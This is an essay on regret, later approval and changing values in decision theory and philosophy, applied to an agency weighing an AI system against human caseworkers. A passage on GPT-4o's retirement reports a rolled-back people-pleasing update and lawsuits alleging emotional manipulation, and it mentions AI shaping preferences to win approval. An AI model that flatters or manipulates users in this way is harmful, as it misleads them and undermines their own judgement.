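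| Option | System reliable (0.62) | System unreliable (0.38) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, without regret | 14 | −6 | 6.4 |
| Keep, without regret | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Replace, with regret | 14 | −20.4 | 0.9 |
| Keep, with regret | −0.4 | 6 | 2.0 |

Regret reverses the ranking here because the penalty for regret rises faster than the shortfall, so one large disappointment outweighs several small ones. If the penalty were proportional to the shortfall, the ranking would never change. Regret does not always favour caution. With the original 0.8 chance of a reliable system, including regret increases Replace's lead from 4 points to about 6.2, because the agency would probably regret passing up a good system.

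The calculation also assumes that people will learn what the other option would have done. If the agency keeps its caseworkers, the public may never find out whether the AI system would have been reliable, and so may never feel the regret that lowers Keep's score by 6.4 points. Keep would then score higher because of the public's ignorance, which is little reason to think it the better service.

Zeelenberg reports that experiments have supported the theory's main assumptions, so it may describe fairly well how people choose. But regret theory doesn't settle whether the agency should care about a later change in values, because it takes the values in the table as fixed. In the theory, a public that chose Replace feels regret only if the system is unreliable. The officials could add a state in which the public's values have changed and give Replace a 2 there. But they would then be choosing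 to count those later values in today's calculation, and the theory doesn't justify that choice.

### Regret as evidence of a flaw

The pill would not repair a bad choice, so perhaps regret matters because of what it reveals about the choice. Howard takes an example from a 2012 article by Kate Greasley about abortion and regret. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who buy a certain car regret it, and you have no reason to think your tastes differ from theirs. You would want to know this before buying. The owners presumably regret buying the car because it breaks down, is unsafe or loses its value quickly, and those faults, rather than the regret, are the reasons against buying it. Learning that they regret it because of its resale value should affect your decision only if you care about resale value and hadn't already allowed for it.

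Howard sums this up as the *Transparency of Regret Principle*, which says that a prediction of regret counts against a decision only to the extent that it points to something the decider already counts against that decision. The principle gives sensible advice in many ordinary cases. For example, if most agencies that replaced their caseworkers regret it because the contractor tripled its fees in the third year, officials who care about cost should look at the fees.

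Thinking about regret can also make people reason better from priorities they already have. *Regret Aversion and Reason-Based Choice* reports experiments on the *decoy effect*, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options makes people more likely to choose that existing option. A contractor could exploit this by offering the agency a second, plainly inferior system at the same price. Prompting people to think about regret eliminated the effect, which people independently judged to be a bad basis for a decision. But the same prompt strengthened people's tendency to choose by the most important attribute, which they judged acceptable. Thinking about regret might therefore lead officials who regard speed as most important to give it even more weight.

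A more ambitious argument uses later regret to settle what people ought to do now. Schroeder (2019), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, identifies two assumptions behind it. One is that rational regret matches a rational later judgement about what one ought to have done. The other resembles *reflection*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1984 principle that you should already believe what you know you will come to believe. Together they imply that if the officials will rationally judge in ten years that they ought to have kept the caseworkers, they should make that judgement today.

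This is persuasive if the officials will simply know more in ten years. If they know that next month's audit will convince them the system is unreliable, they shouldn't sign the contract this month. It is much less persuasive if they will judge differently because what they want has changed. A thirty-year-old who finds opera tedious isn't wrong just because they know they will love it at sixty.

Howard thinks the Transparency Principle fails in the same sort of case. When a choice may change what someone values, the later regret may be about something they don't care about now and have no reason to care about yet. Howard describes drinking a glass of very fine wine. It was delicious but spoiled Howard's enjoyment of cheap wine, and Howard would rarely get to drink the expensive kind again. Howard regrets drinking it but doesn't think the choice was a mistake at the time. A more serious example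 comes from Jennifer Morton's work on students who are the first in their families to go to college, and who can lose close ties to their families and communities by succeeding.

D'Arms and Jacobson would say that regret about the wine is unfitting, because they think people should regret only errors that they could and should have recognised. In their view, the point of regret is to make people act differently next time. Howard replies that living with the consequences of a choice can teach someone to act differently even if they made no error. Howard seems right, at least about people who will face a similar choice again. Someone who no longer enjoys cheap wine may become warier of other luxuries without thinking that it was foolish to drink the first glass of fine wine.

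For the agency, the principle implies that officials can ignore the forecast entirely if today's public doesn't mind who hears a claim. A defender could reply that the officials surely already care whether the public will be satisfied with the service in ten years, so the later disapproval does point to something they count against Replace. But if such a general concern is enough, almost every prediction of regret would pass the principle's test, and the officials would still need to know how much that concern should count.

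### Regret as a warning about changing values

Howard uses a medical case to explain what predicted regret can add. Some patients whose lymphoma has returned can have very high-dose chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own stem cells. The treatment weakens the immune system so much that they may spend the first month of recovery in isolation. Before treatment, patients often say they have no choice, because they think the only alternative is death. Afterwards, a significant number say they would not consent to it again. Miles Little, who studied these patients with colleagues, suggested that doctors should raise the possibility of regret beforehand.

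It isn't obvious what knowing about other patients' regret would add. These patients know the treatment will be painful, most have had chemotherapy before, and they have decided that a chance of survival is worth the pain. Under the Transparency Principle, a patient who has already taken the pain into account has nothing more to learn from that regret.

Howard thinks the patient does learn something. She had assumed she understood the pain because she remembered her earlier treatment. When she hears that people with similar histories wish they had refused, she may realise that this pain could be of a kind she can't imagine, and that going through it could change what matters most to her. She becomes less sure of her estimate of the pain, rather than just raising it, and can now seriously consider palliative care, which she had hardly regarded as an option.

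Little's study followed a small group of patients, so it shows that such regret occurs but not how common it is. The possibility of regret also doesn't mean that the patient should refuse treatment. She may think hard about that possibility and still choose the transplant, and Howard gives no rule for how much it should count. The warning gives her a reason to deliberate further, which is weaker than a reason to choose differently.

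The warning adds little for officials whose calculation already includes a 0.7 chance that the standard will change. It is more useful to officials who have listed only the public's present concerns. If they hear that people elsewhere regret losing their caseworkers for reasons nobody foresaw, they have reason to suspect that their own list is incomplete too.

Schroeder also thinks that the most obvious accounts of anticipated regret fail to make sense of how people use it in major life decisions, and appeals instead to the role of narrative in how people understand themselves. Narrative may explain why someone choosing a career worries about looking back on it in old age, but it is harder to apply to a welfare office.

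### Four ways to use a prediction of regret

Howard compares four ways people might use a prediction of regret when a choice may transform them. The most direct is to avoid any option they expect to regret. This fails because people can often expect to regret every option. Someone may regret buying a house because of the mortgage, or renting because of the rent. *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* (White 2017) discusses Carla Bagnoli's example of Jackie, who is equally talented at modern dance and architecture and equally drawn to both. Whichever she chooses, she will feel some regret about the other. The agency could easily be in this position. If it keeps its caseworkers, people who wait months for their money may wish it had chosen the AI system.

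People might instead compare how intense the regret would be, as the reluctant parents seem to do. Howard objects that if the parents are predicting how bad they will feel, they are trying to imagine an experience unlike any they have had. This objection depends on Paul's view of imagination, which Harman disputes. Howard also objects that if the parents are judging which outcome would be *more regrettable*, they are using their present values, which may change.

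Comparing the intensity of regrets could also lead the agency to wrongly refuse more people. Officials may find it much worse to imagine a machine wrongly refusing a sick man than a tired caseworker doing the same. Suppose the AI system would wrongly refuse 300 people a year and the caseworkers 500. If the officials chose the caseworkers because that regret is less vivid, 200 more people a year would go without the money they are owed, and they might reasonably object to the officials' imagination mattering so much.

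Howard thinks it is better to compare how likely people are to regret each option, because no one has to imagine the experience or share the later judgement. The comparison can use reports from people who have already made the choice, which also helps with people's tendency to overestimate future regret. But the data may be poor. Opponents of abortion in the United States have argued that many women come to regret it, and Justice Anthony Kennedy gave weight to this possibility in the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Gonzales v. Carhart*, while admitting that the Court had found no reliable data. Howard notes that the evidence has not supported the opponents' claim. Social norms also make it easier to admit regretting an abortion than regretting a child, so even a careful survey could mislead.

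People surveyed by an agency would face similar pressures. Managers who bought an AI system have a motive to call it a success, and caseworkers who lost their jobs have a motive to call it a failure. Howard suggests that expressions of regret may be more reliable than expressions of satisfaction, because people adapt to their circumstances and protect themselves from self-blame. If people still regret a choice despite these tendencies, something may be wrong with it. Howard adds that psychologists have not studied this difference in reliability much. The survey should also ask people whether they would have chosen differently, because someone like Jackie could say she regrets her choice and still make it again.

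The likelihood of regret also leaves out how much better or worse each option would be. Suppose Keep will score 6 in ten years, and there is a 0.7 chance that Replace will score 5 and a 0.3 chance that it will score 10. The public is then more than twice as likely to regret Replace as Keep. Yet Replace's expected score is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, which is higher than Keep's. The officials need to know how strongly people will prefer one option to the other, as well as how many will.

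Howard's main objection to comparing likelihoods is that a doctor, a judge or a lawmaker could do the same calculation on a patient's behalf. This objection is close to Paul's complaint about impersonal choice, and it matters little for a public agency.

Howard prefers to use predicted regret as a reason to reconsider one's present priorities and options, as the lymphoma patient does. The officials may have thought they had to choose between the AI system and a growing backlog, much as the patients thought they had to choose between the transplant and death. If the officials heard that people elsewhere miss being able to explain themselves to someone, they might ask what a caseworker does in a hearing besides reach a decision, and whether they could keep that part of the service. They might also conclude that the backlog harms claimants more than losing the hearings would, and choose Replace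 after all.

The weakness of this approach is that officials who have already settled on Replace can easily reconsider without seriously questioning their choice, then sign the contract. Comparing likelihoods at least produces a number that other people can check. It would make sense for the agency to do both, first asking what people might come to care about and then estimating how likely and how strong the later preference would be.

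### If the decision was justified at the time

McQueen would tell the officials to worry less. Under McQueen's *Justified Decision Perspective*, you should reject regret about a past decision if it was supported by reasons that were available to you then and that came from your *practical identity*, meaning your values, projects, roles and commitments at the time. Joe, for example, wanted to study music but chose physics to please his parents. He has good reason to regret his choice because it went against what he valued. Kim, the banker who now wishes she had been an activist, does not, because she wanted a career in finance when she chose it.

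McQueen applies this even to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought something would be wrong with a driver who felt no regret about his part in it. McQueen describes a careful driver, Sarah, who could not have seen or heard the child coming. She may be horrified by what happened, but McQueen thinks she should not reproach herself or drive any differently.

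McQueen concludes that we should also worry less about future regret. If a decision is justified now, we shouldn't regret it later, so we have little reason to fear that we will. Officials who chose Replace carefully, according to the public's values at the time, could give their critics this answer in ten years.

McQueen's argument would be a good answer to a charge of incompetence. But *Regret in Decision Making*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, separates regret about decisions into a comparison of the outcome with what might have been and self-blame for having chosen badly. McQueen's argument addresses self-blame. Sarah can be right not to blame herself and still wish more than anything that she had taken another road. In the same way, the later public can agree that the officials acted reasonably and still want the caseworkers back. The officials are trying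 to take that preference into account, and it can exist without anyone being at fault.

The officials also risk arguing in a circle. Whether Replace is justified today depends on whether they have considered every relevant reason, and the forecast of regret may be one. So they cannot dismiss the forecast on the grounds that the decision is already justified.

McQueen accepts that known future feelings can count. If you know you always regret overeating, you have a reason to stop before you are too full. McQueen makes an exception for transformative choices, agreeing with Paul that people cannot know how such choices will make them feel.

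That exception doesn't cover officials who have good evidence of a 0.7 chance that the public will turn against Replace. McQueen might reply that a 0.7 chance falls short of knowledge. But officials would not ignore a 0.7 chance that the system will break down, and it is hard to see why they should demand more certainty about people's values than about software.

McQueen could also reply that the person who overeats already dislikes being too full, whereas today's public does not yet care about a human hearing, so the later regret may not be connected to anything in the public's present practical identity. This may be a good reply for someone choosing only for themselves, but an agency's practical identity includes its roles and commitments, one of which is to serve the people who will claim welfare in ten years. The officials can therefore have a reason to consider what those people will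 value, though this doesn't determine how much weight they should give it.

McQueen's advice is harder for the agency to follow because its choice is hard to reverse. McQueen tells Kim to stop reproaching herself and adds that her unhappiness is a good reason to change careers now. The later public could likewise stop blaming the officials, but it could not easily get its caseworkers back.

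## What if people will approve of whatever was chosen?

A choice can change people's values so that they later approve or disapprove of it. Suppose a new forecast shows that ten years after Replace, people will be used to getting a decision within the hour and will not want to explain a divorce or an illness to a stranger. The forecast also shows that ten years after Keep, people will know their caseworkers by name and dislike the idea of a machine reading their file.

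| | Score for Replace | Score for Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Public in ten years, after Replace | 9 | 3 |
| Public in ten years, after Keep | 4 | 8 |

Whichever option the officials pick, the public will probably be glad they picked it, so the officials can't use that approval to choose between the two. They might still be tempted to choose Replace because 9 is more than 8, or to conclude that they can't go wrong.

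### Harman's "I'll be glad I did it" argument

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives grounds for resisting both temptations. Her first example is an evening when she can either work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means the opposite of regret, which is preferring what happened, all things considered, whether or not she feels happy about it.

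Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would be a better mother later and that a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that she would love the child and would never wish she had waited. If Harman's reasoning about the paper is good, the girl can apparently use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have the baby now, even though she should clearly wait.

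Harman suggests that both pieces of reasoning rely on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you won't by then be worse informed or a worse judge of value. Harman models this on van Fraassen's reflection principle for beliefs, which has some appeal because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. A better-informed future self is therefore a kind of expert. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed target, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love.

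Harman rejects one defence of the principle, that love has warped the young mother's judgement. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, and still reasonably prefer that this child exists. At fourteen she has no such child to love, so she doesn't have this reason yet, and predicting that she will have it doesn't give it to her.

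Philosophers disagree about what changes in between. According to abstracts on PhilArchive, Kieran Setiya explains the shift by the moral importance of a person's existence and denies that love or attachment explains it, while Camil Golub appeals to personal attachments and to a person's sense of their own biography. The agency's AI system is not a child, so if Setiya is right, the mother's case does little to justify the public's gladness about Replace. Golub's view makes that gladness easier to defend, because people may have built ten years of their lives around the service.

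The officials can still choose wrongly even if people will approve of whatever they choose. The girl, too, will be glad whether she has the baby now or waits. If she waits, she may have a son in her twenties and be thankful that she didn't have a baby at fourteen. Harman denies that this makes both choices reasonable, because having the baby now would still make the girl's life go much worse. In the same way, if the AI system wrongly refused twice as many people as the caseworkers do, the public's eventual contentment would not make Replace a reasonable choice.

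### When gladness is evidence

Harman still thinks her reasoning about the paper is good. Her evening will go better if she works, which explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is a sign that working is the better option, but not the reason it is better.

Harman lists several *defeaters*, facts that stop gladness from being such a sign. The gladness may be unreasonable, as when someone takes a drug that makes them happy with terrible decisions. It may come from misleading evidence, as when an explorer wrongly believes that an expedition has made a great discovery. It may also come from love or attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman says the list is partial, and that someone who doesn't know about a defeater may be reasoning well but be unlucky.

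Officials can use the list to ask why the public would be glad of Replace. If people will be glad because they get their money sooner, officials can count that speed in Replace's favour today. If they will be glad because the agency has hidden its wrongful refusals, their approval is worthless as evidence. The hardest case is a public that can no longer picture dealing with caseworkers, because nobody has deceived these people and their preference may be reasonable.

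How glad someone would be of a choice isn't a reliable guide either. In a footnote, Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a happy career but is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, while if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence. If she made the choice she would be *more* glad of, she would have the fifth child, which is the wrong choice.

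Readers could make the same mistake with the agency's table. People who have lived with Replace rate it six points above Keep, while people who have lived with Keep rate it only four points above Replace. The wider gap may just mean that an instant decision on a phone creates stronger habits than a good caseworker does. It is also unclear whether a 9 from one public and an 8 from the other are on the same scale. Peter Baumann argues in a 2018 article that when a big decision shapes the standards by which a person will later judge it, the options may not be comparable and the person may have no reason to choose either.

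Baumann's conclusion seems too strong in the agency's case. The officials can't use the two later standards to rank the options, but they can still estimate how many people each service would wrongly refuse and how long claimants would wait.

### The dispute over deafness

Harman's other main example is much more controversial. The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. They expect that if they decline, they will love the deaf adult he becomes and be glad of their choice. Harman argues that this gladness does not justify declining. She also argues that they should prefer the implant, because she thinks the value of Deaf culture doesn't outweigh the ways being deaf limits a life.

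In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) agrees that the parents' reasoning is faulty but thinks they may have reached the right decision. Howard replies that Harman has not shown that the losses outweigh what a deaf life offers, and that many members of the Deaf community would deny that they do. An implant doesn't make a child hearing. If early surgery leads a family to give up sign language, it may harm the child's overall language and emotional development. Many of the hardships come from how other people treat deafness. Howard points to Martha's Vineyard, an island where deafness was not a disability from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth.

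Harman accepts part of this reasoning in other cases. She says that parents should not change a child's race or sexual orientation to spare the child prejudice, and calls it a hard question why deafness is different. She answers that most of the burdens of deafness do not come from prejudice. The critics have a strong case that she moves too quickly here, but her argument against Reflection for Desires does not need the deafness example, because the case of the fourteen-year-old is enough. She denies that deaf adults' gladness about being deaf settles what parents should choose for a baby, but she does not think that the gladness is mistaken.

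### Why regret may be better evidence

If people tend to become attached to whatever they get, officials should expect approval whether the choice was good or bad, and regret is more surprising. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of publics come to approve of a good choice and 70 per cent come to approve of a bad one. An official who gives a choice even odds of being good and then learns that people approve of it should raise the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. If the official instead learns that people regret it, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent.

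This is one way to explain Howard's suggestion that reports of regret may be more reliable than reports of satisfaction. But the calculation depends on people coming to approve of what was chosen, and not everyone does. Howard mentions Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth* who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. If the public complains about every welfare office it has had, its regret is no better evidence than Mary's gladness.

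The officials could guard against this by looking at both options together. Harman considers the principle that you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. Her examples do not refute this principle, because in all of them people will be glad either way. The principle would favour Keep if the public came to prefer Keep even after ten years of Replace. It favours neither option in the present table, where each public prefers what it has.

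Harman leaves open whether even this principle is true. Attachment can make it reasonable to be glad of a choice that was not for the best, so perhaps a *reasonable aversion* could make it reasonable to regret a choice that was for the best. Her example is an act that leads to your being tortured. But it is hard to see how being tortured could be best for you, and if it were the only way to save your child, you couldn't reasonably regret it.

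A closer example might be one where the agency's AI system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers would have, but one of its mistakes leads to a claimant's death. People in her town may wish for the rest of their lives that the agency had never bought the system, and it would be harsh to call them unreasonable. This doesn't quite meet Harman's definition, which requires the choice to have been better in every way the person should care about, because Keep would have been better for the woman who died. But it shows how regret, like gladness, can come from attachment to particular people.

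### A rule against foreseeable regret

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, defends a rule named after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". A rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their own decisions. Arntzenius states one version of it, *Desire Reflection*, as an equation:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to you now, Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to you later, and E₁ is the probability-weighted average you now expect. The rule lets your tastes change, so you can prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

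Someone who breaks the rule risks paying for nothing. They might pay a merchant ten cents today to change a later order from orange juice to coffee, then another ten cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius admits that a person who expects to switch back can refuse to pay the first ten cents, but he still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying.

The full rule seems too demanding when values change. Suppose Fernando wants to give part of his pension to charity but knows that he will later prefer portraits of himself. The rule would fault him for wanting to give, and it is hard to see why the later preference should win. Arntzenius's own argument needs only a weaker rule, which forbids foreseeable reversals that come purely from learning new evidence. If a friend began with the same beliefs and values as you, has since learned more, and can only tell you what to do, you should take the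 friend's advice. That reasoning does not apply to a public that has come to want different things.

Another familiar problem for the rule is that every option may lead to regret. Arntzenius discusses Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 0.01 chance that he is one, so the expected value of pressing is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. But he also thinks that pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. Once he decides to press, the chance rises to 0.9 and the expected value falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, so he regrets his decision. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath and wishes he were pressing.

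Arntzenius's solution, which he admits is odd, is that Johnny should finish deliberating with a probability of 1 in 11 that he will press. Officials who would regret whichever option they chose can hardly finish deliberating 9 per cent sure that they will sign the contract. In the present table, however, neither option leads to regret, so the rule excludes nothing. Harman notes that her counterexamples don't affect Arntzenius's rule, although reasonable aversions, if they exist, would refute it.

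### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain *adaptive preferences*. On his account, as Howard presents it, people form these preferences without noticing, in response to having fewer options. Other philosophers call a preference adaptive only if it arose under oppression or favours a worse option. Elster's version is useful to the officials because they can suspect a preference based on how it arose, without first agreeing on which service is better.

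In the agency's table, the public after Replace can't easily get its caseworkers back, and it may rate Keep a 3 partly to reconcile itself to the loss. After Keep, the public could still buy an AI system, so its 8 for Keep is less likely to be a way of coping with a lost option. The 8 may still reflect habit, or ignorance of how good the AI system would have been, but the officials have one more reason to distrust the 9 than the 8.

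An adaptive preference need not be bad for the person who has it. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that once an experience has transformed someone, getting what they now want may be better for them than getting what they would otherwise have wanted. The preference can still be objectionable before the transformation, because the person might have been better off with a different one. If this is right, a later government could have good reason to keep an AI system for people who have built their lives around it, even if earlier officials should never have bought it.

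### Choosing for other people

Parents often tell a child who hates piano practice, "You'll be glad I made you do it." Howard distinguishes this claim from Harman's question, which is what a person should do, all things considered. The parent is claiming that it is permissible to make the child practice. A parent may be permitted to do something that isn't best for the child, since parents also have jobs and other people to care for.

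The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a wager that children will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions. John Rawls was more suspicious of later approval. In his example, a psychiatrist uses shock therapy or a similar treatment to change a patient's philosophical beliefs, and the patient afterwards sincerely endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. For Rawls, that endorsement does not justify the treatment. If the patient approves only because of the treatment, the justification is circular.

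Howard thinks Rawls goes too far, because every value has some cause and we don't object to music lessons merely because they produce people who love music. The test is whether the person comes to have reasons of their own. A claimant has such a reason if she is glad of Replace because it let her apply at midnight while caring for her father, but not if she approves only because of ten years of agency advertising.

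Howard describes an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns who reportedly told French television viewers that his father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The man seemed grateful. His father could have predicted this, but breaking the boy's legs was still plainly wrong. Howard argues that the father considered only one future. The son may be glad of his life as a clown because broken legs left him few other options. He would also have been glad of his life with healthy legs, and nobody would have had reason to suspect that gladness. So his later approval supports only the decision to leave his legs alone.

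Howard therefore proposes comparing the attitudes that each option would produce. A choice made for someone has good support if they would reasonably be glad of it *and* would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Stevie would reasonably be glad either way, so the comparison favors neither option and his parents have to decide on other grounds. Unlike Harman, Howard doesn't dismiss gladness because it comes from attachment, but denies that gladness alone is ever a sufficient reason. Even Harman's paper example works only because she would regret choosing the film. If the alternative had been an evening with an old friend, she would have been glad of that too.

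The agency falls somewhere between the clown's father and Stevie's parents. Disbanding the caseworkers takes away an option, which makes Replace look like the father's choice. A defender of Replace could reply that a service open all night gives people more options than it removes. Howard's test can't settle this, because we must first decide what counts as narrowing someone's options, and people who disagree about Replace will probably disagree about that too.

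Officials also have less excuse than parents for relying on a prediction that people will be glad later. Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of who has authority to decide for someone else. A two-year-old can't take part in the decision about the implant, but most claimants are adults who can say now whether they object to losing their caseworkers. If they object, telling them they will be glad in ten years treats them rather like children.

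### The return of GPT-4o

People have already become attached to an AI system and then lost it. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its warm and chatty style, in May 2024, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day GPT-5 launched. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions online, users filled the session with pleas to bring GPT-4o back, and within days paying subscribers had it again. In *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 calls this the movement's only victory.

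OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would remove the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, because newer models had improved and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers until 3 April to use it in custom versions of ChatGPT. Outside developers could still build products on it, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

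Some users still object to the model's removal. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters two weeks after the company removed it in February, and by October 2026 a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. 量子位 notes that the campaigners' demands have shrunk, from returning the model, to publishing it so others could run it, to promising not to delete it.

Nobody could have been attached to GPT-4o before it existed, so deploying it created an attachment that later gave OpenAI a reason to keep it. That attachment may be reasonable, especially for people who had built their work around the model. But by Harman's reasoning, it doesn't show that OpenAI was right to release GPT-4o in that form, or that the same people would have been worse off with a different model from the start.

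Some of the approval may also have had a less respectable source. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made it praise almost anything users said, including plainly dangerous decisions. Several lawsuits allege that it manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If flattery explains why someone wants the model back, Harman's defeaters apply more clearly than they do to a writer who misses a useful collaborator. (Whether an AI system might change people's preferences in order to win their approval is a further problem.)

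It is hard to tell how many people felt this way. The petition presumably overrepresents the most attached users. The 0.1 per cent figure may be too low because, according to another petition, ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Even if the figure is accurate, it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the model. An agency that had disbanded its caseworkers would have nothing similar to restore, however many people signed a petition.

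The same thing happened with a newer model in November 2026, when Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of GPT-5.6 were mourning its coming retirement and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Perhaps each model creates its own supporters, as each option does in the agency's table. But the fans could be right that the new model is worse for what they do. To find out, researchers could randomly assign new users to one of two models for a year and then let everyone try both. If each group mostly wanted to keep the model it started with, its approval would be very weak evidence of which model was better.

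## How much weight should future values have against present ones?

Officials who expect the public's values to change need some way to combine the two columns of the agency's table. The simplest is a weighted average. The share that goes to the later standard is the *future weight*, w, a number from 0 to 1, and the present standard gets the rest. If the shift in values is certain, Replace is worth

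(1 − w) × 10 + w × 2 = 10 − 8w

and Keep is worth 6 whatever w is. The options tie at w = 0.5, so Keep wins only if later values count for more than present ones.

Officials will rarely be certain that the shift will happen. If it has probability q, and the public otherwise keeps giving Replace a 10, then Replace is worth 10 − 8wq, and Keep is better only when w × q is more than 0.5. With the earlier forecast of q = 0.7, w has to be above about 0.71. If q is 0.5 or less, Replace is never worth less than Keep, even if present values get no weight.

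| Future weight (w) | Replace, shift certain | Replace, 0.7 chance of shift | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 |

The break-even weight also depends on how strongly each public prefers its favourite. If Replace leads by L points now and will certainly trail by D points later, the break-even weight is L / (L + D). If the later public also came to value caseworkers more and gave Keep a 9, Replace would trail by 7 and the break-even weight would fall to 4/11, or about 0.36.

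### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of someone who refuses to defer to his later self. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr, a young Russian count and socialist, will inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants when his father dies, and only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. Pyotr has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise not to cancel the document even if he later asks her to. Years later, when his father dies, Pyotr has become thoroughly bourgeois and asks Anna to cancel it.

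Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, even though someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man who received the promise. The older Pyotr therefore can't release Anna, just as you couldn't release your father from a promise he made to your mother.

If young Pyotr had given his later values a large weight, he might not have signed, and would have kept the land for an older self whose outlook he despised. But if later values have no weight, any twenty-year-old may bind themselves for the next fifty years.

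The example may be persuasive partly because the peasants need the land whatever Pyotr thinks. If young Pyotr were instead a reactionary who made Anna promise never to let him give the estates away, and he became a socialist at fifty, far fewer people would want Anna to hold him to his earlier wishes. If that is right, our judgement of the original case depends on which values are better as well as which came first.

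### Answers that avoid averaging

One argument for setting w at zero is that people have to decide by the values they hold, and they don't yet hold their later ones. They can still take the future into account, since someone who wants their older self to be content will already score options with that in mind. The philosopher Sarah Moss pressed Pettigrew on this point, and he agrees that the argument would succeed if utilities were just a summary of a person's choices. But he takes them to be real strengths of desire, and he distinguishes what a person wants now from the values they should decide by, which may take account of their values at other times. He also objects that if people should always decide by their present values, they could never have reason to outgrow them unless doing so served those values.

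Thomas Nagel defended the opposite attitude to time in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If you will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian, you have a reason to start learning now, even if you don't feel like it. Denying this means treating the present as specially real, when it is only one time among others in your life. Socrates makes a related point in Plato's *Protagoras* when he says that pleasures, like objects, look bigger when they are near.

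These arguments are strongest for *goods* at different times, such as pleasure or being able to order dinner in Rome. Giving equal weight to opposed *standards* is a further step. You can accept that pain at seventy matters as much as pain today and still deny that the politics you will hold at seventy should influence your vote this year.

If every year of the AI system's life counts equally, w depends on how long the system runs, so it need not be 0.5. Suppose the public's standard changes suddenly after ten years. If the system runs for fifteen years, the later standard covers five of them, so w is one third and Replace wins. If it runs for forty years, w is 0.75 and Keep wins. The break-even point is twenty years.

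A third answer is Stigler and Becker's claim that values only seem to change. Pettigrew grants this in simple cases, such as someone who always wants a pleasant taste but gets it from lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays. To cover every case, a defender could say that people always want whatever they endorse at the time, so each moment of a life should be scored by the values the person holds then.

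Pettigrew replies with the example of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she will care about having finished a book, not about the writing itself. Once she finishes, she will no longer care about having written one. She will never have what she values at the time, yet it would hardly be irrational for her to write the book.

Perhaps the deeper standard is the set of values a person would *like* to have. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolous ones, so he has a reason to spend time with a more playful friend. Pettigrew objects that such wishes often change along with the values themselves. He also sees no general reason for Giang to change his values to fit the wish when he could drop the wish instead. In a 2021 review of the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, David Strohmaier suggests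 that these higher-order values deserve more than the three pages they get. They seem useful to the agency, because if people say they would hate to become indifferent to how claimants are treated, officials have a reason to discount any later indifference.

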